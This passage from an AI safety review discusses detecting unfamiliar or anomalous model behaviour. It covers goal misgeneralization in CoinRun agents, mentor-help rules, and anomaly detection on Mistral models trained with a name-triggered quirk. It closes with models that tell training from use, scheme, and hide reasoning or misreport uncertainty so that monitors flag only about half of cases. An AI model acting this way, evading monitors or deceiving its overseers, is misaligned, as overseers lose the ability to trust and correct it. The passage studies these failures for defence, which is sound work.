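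Post-training can make a model overconfident without making its confidence less useful for detecting errors because, as with images, a detector needs only the order of the probabilities. Suppose a pre-trained model answers 500 questions with 90% confidence and gets 90% right, and another 500 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. After post-training, it gives the same answers, but with confidences of 99% and 95%. Its average confidence is now 97%, although only 75% of its answers are right. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is still 0.70, because every question in the first group still ranks above every question in the second.

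A developer can therefore use questions with known answers to choose a probability threshold, and have the model abstain when it falls below that threshold. The probabilities can't serve as estimates of the error rate, so any method that assumes calibration will fail. The finding also covers only correctness on multiple-choice questions. A model can be entirely confident that "your playlist is ready" comes next even if the playlist doesn't exist, because the probability measures how likely the text is, not whether the assistant is being honest.

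### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) took agents trained on these levels and tested them on new ones with the coin in a random place. The agents avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fit the training data equally well, just as shape and brightness did for the bright dogs and dark cats. Goal misgeneralization is the paper's term for such cases, in which an agent stays competent but pursues an unintended goal.

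A little variety in training can be enough for an agent to learn the intended goal. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins wherever they were. This approach only works if developers know which feature to vary.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) instead let the agent ask for help when a situation seemed unfamiliar, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on the standard levels and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 of these random-coin levels, and the expert chose the next action whenever the first agent's detector flagged a situation as unfamiliar.

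They first tried five scores based on the probabilities the agent gives to its possible actions, such as the highest probability or the entropy. With each of the five, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help, and no score was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the misplaced coin, and rarely when it first met the coin.

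The frequency of requests also suggests that these scores barely responded to the change. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds on the training levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile would trigger on 20% of steps there. It also triggered on almost exactly 20% of steps in the new levels, so the detection rate was about equal to the false-alarm rate, as it would be for random scores.

Next, they tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores each input by its distance from that point. With the screen image as input, Deep SVDD barely improved on the action probabilities, perhaps because the coin takes up very few pixels. It did better with the agent's internal features as input, but its alarms were still unrelated to the appearance of the coin.

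Asking for help at random moments worked significantly better than using the action probabilities, and about as well as Deep SVDD. Random requests occur throughout the level, so the expert can intervene before the agent passes the coin.

To find out how much better a detector could be, the researchers trained two controllers on the new levels, which a real detector could not do. One used the screen image and asked for help on 11.4% of the steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used the agent's internal features and asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. Both controllers did far better than any of the detectors, but only the first appeared to react to the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin at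 all. Going right was enough in training, so the agent never needed to recognise the coin.

### Asking for help after a long time without success

Plaut describes a follow-up study by Czempin, Trinh and others that was not yet public when he wrote. It adds a second game, Maze, in which a mouse has to find cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that the training mazes have the cheese only near the top-right corner, so an agent can succeed by learning to go to the corner. Plaut reports that in the research on both games, sophisticated OOD detectors could not identify the change, and that a simple rule of asking for help after working on a level for a while without solving it did better.

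This rule relies directly on generalisation within the training distribution. An agent that reliably finishes familiar levels quickly will seldom exceed a time limit chosen on such levels, so false alarms are rare. If it is still playing long after the limit, something about the level is probably different. The score doesn't use the agent's features, so it doesn't matter that they omit the coin.

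However, the rule detects only failures that delay success. An agent that finishes quickly but does damage along the way will not trigger it, and advice that comes after the damage helps little. The rule also requires a clear signal of success, which a game provides but many real tasks do not. The study is not yet public, so nobody else can check how large the advantage was or how the researchers chose the time limit.

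Plaut argues that agents should ask for help because some unfamiliar situations are ambiguous whatever detector an agent has. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered surfaces and then finds a vase in its way. Its training data are compatible with breaking the vase being bad, good or unimportant, so only new information can show which is true. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) continues the theoretical work on this idea, with an agent that can also transfer knowledge between similar states.

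For agents based on language models, he and other colleagues tested a simpler form of caution. They told the agent in its instructions that it could quit, and should do so if it couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. However, this method does not depend on detecting unfamiliar inputs, because an agent may quit a task that is obviously dangerous even if similar tasks were common in its training.

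Researchers may also be able to predict before deployment which goal an agent will pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) frames this as predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training process. The study covers more than 100 training processes and tests each agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Looking for unusual causes

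Some failures leave the output looking normal, such as when an assistant gives a correct answer for a bad reason. Scores based on errors can't detect these failures. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the problem of mechanistic anomaly detection, which covers such cases. Developers start with a trusted dataset on which they assume the model behaves well. They record the model's internal activity on those inputs, then flag a new input if the model's behaviour on it seems to have a different internal cause.

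EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, tested the approach on models deliberately given a quirk. It trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one set of names ("Alice" and similar) and to follow an unreliable rule if it contained another ("Bob" and similar). The trusted data had easy questions with four of the Alice names. The test had hard questions with twelve other names of each type, and the detector had to separate the Alice prompts from the Bob prompts.

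The best detector that judged each input separately used the Mahalanobis distance of the model's internal activations and had an average AUROC of 0.87 across the question collections. The best average rose to 0.94 when detectors could first examine the whole unlabelled test set. That setting is easier here because every Bob prompt triggers the same kind of quirk, so the anomalies form a group. If every anomaly had a different cause, examining the whole set might help much less.

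The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.87 across the ten collections. It reached at least 0.988 on seven of them, so it must have averaged about 0.6 or less on the other three. Those three covered science questions, the sentiment of texts, and whether one sentence follows from another. In the science collection, the answer was "true" for more than 95% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 95% of the hard ones, so the trusted data were a poor guide to normal behaviour on the test.

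The AUROC was about the same on questions where the Alice and Bob rules give the same answer (0.87) as on those where they differ (0.86). The detector could therefore recognise the unusual mode even when the answer was normal, which cannot be done by comparing answers.

It is less clear that the detector recognised unusual causes, since the activations might be unusual for reasons that do not affect the answer. Attribution patching comes closer to Christiano's idea because it estimates how much each part of the network influences the output. Detectors based on it were less accurate on average, though they did better when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Combining the two kinds of information did not significantly improve detection.

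EleutherAI also tried to detect adversarial images. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.8 for an ordinary image classifier but did no better than chance for a classifier trained to resist such attacks. EleutherAI did not test attacks aimed at the detector itself.

These experiments also favour the detector because the researchers designed the models so that "Alice" and "Bob" behaviour differed clearly, and excluded two further collections on which they could not get the models to learn a strong enough quirk. In an ordinary model, an unwanted way of reaching answers may overlap with the normal ones, and the model may already use it on some of the trusted data. The detector would then treat it as normal, just as a detector fitted to all the training images learns to accept those that the classifier gets wrong.

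### A model that can tell training from use

All these methods estimate normal behaviour from tests on familiar inputs. A model that can tell whether it is in training or in use could behave well in the tests and differently afterwards, even on requests that look familiar. The held-out error, though accurate for the tests, would then put no limit on errors in use. The inputs must differ in some way for the model to tell them apart, but the difference may be as small as a date or the absence of some sign of testing. A detector can overlook such a difference, as the detectors in CoinRun overlooked the coin.

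Plaut treats the move from supervised to unsupervised situations as a critical change of distribution, and deception as a failure of good behaviour to generalise across that change. This description doesn't make the change easier to detect. MOOD's scheming conversations give a rough idea of how hard detection is. The assistant writes in its reasoning that it may be under evaluation and sets out a harmful plan, yet the best combination with Gemma 2 9B flagged only about half of these conversations. If a model kept such reasoning out of its text, there would be even less for perplexity to detect.

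The objection is even stronger against methods that rely on the model to report its own uncertainty. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He replies that he intends his approach as part of training, not as a monitor for catching misaligned models after deployment. He wants developers to use it to produce an agent that is uncertain about its true objective and so has a reason to ask for help. An agent that has learned this uncertainty has no hidden goal to protect by staying silent.

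The reply supports training agents to ask for help, but it does not support external monitors such as those in MOOD, which have to work on models whose training may have gone wrong. It also depends on whether training can produce the right kind of uncertainty. The CoinRun agent's training data did not settle what its goal was, yet it ran past the coin without asking for help.
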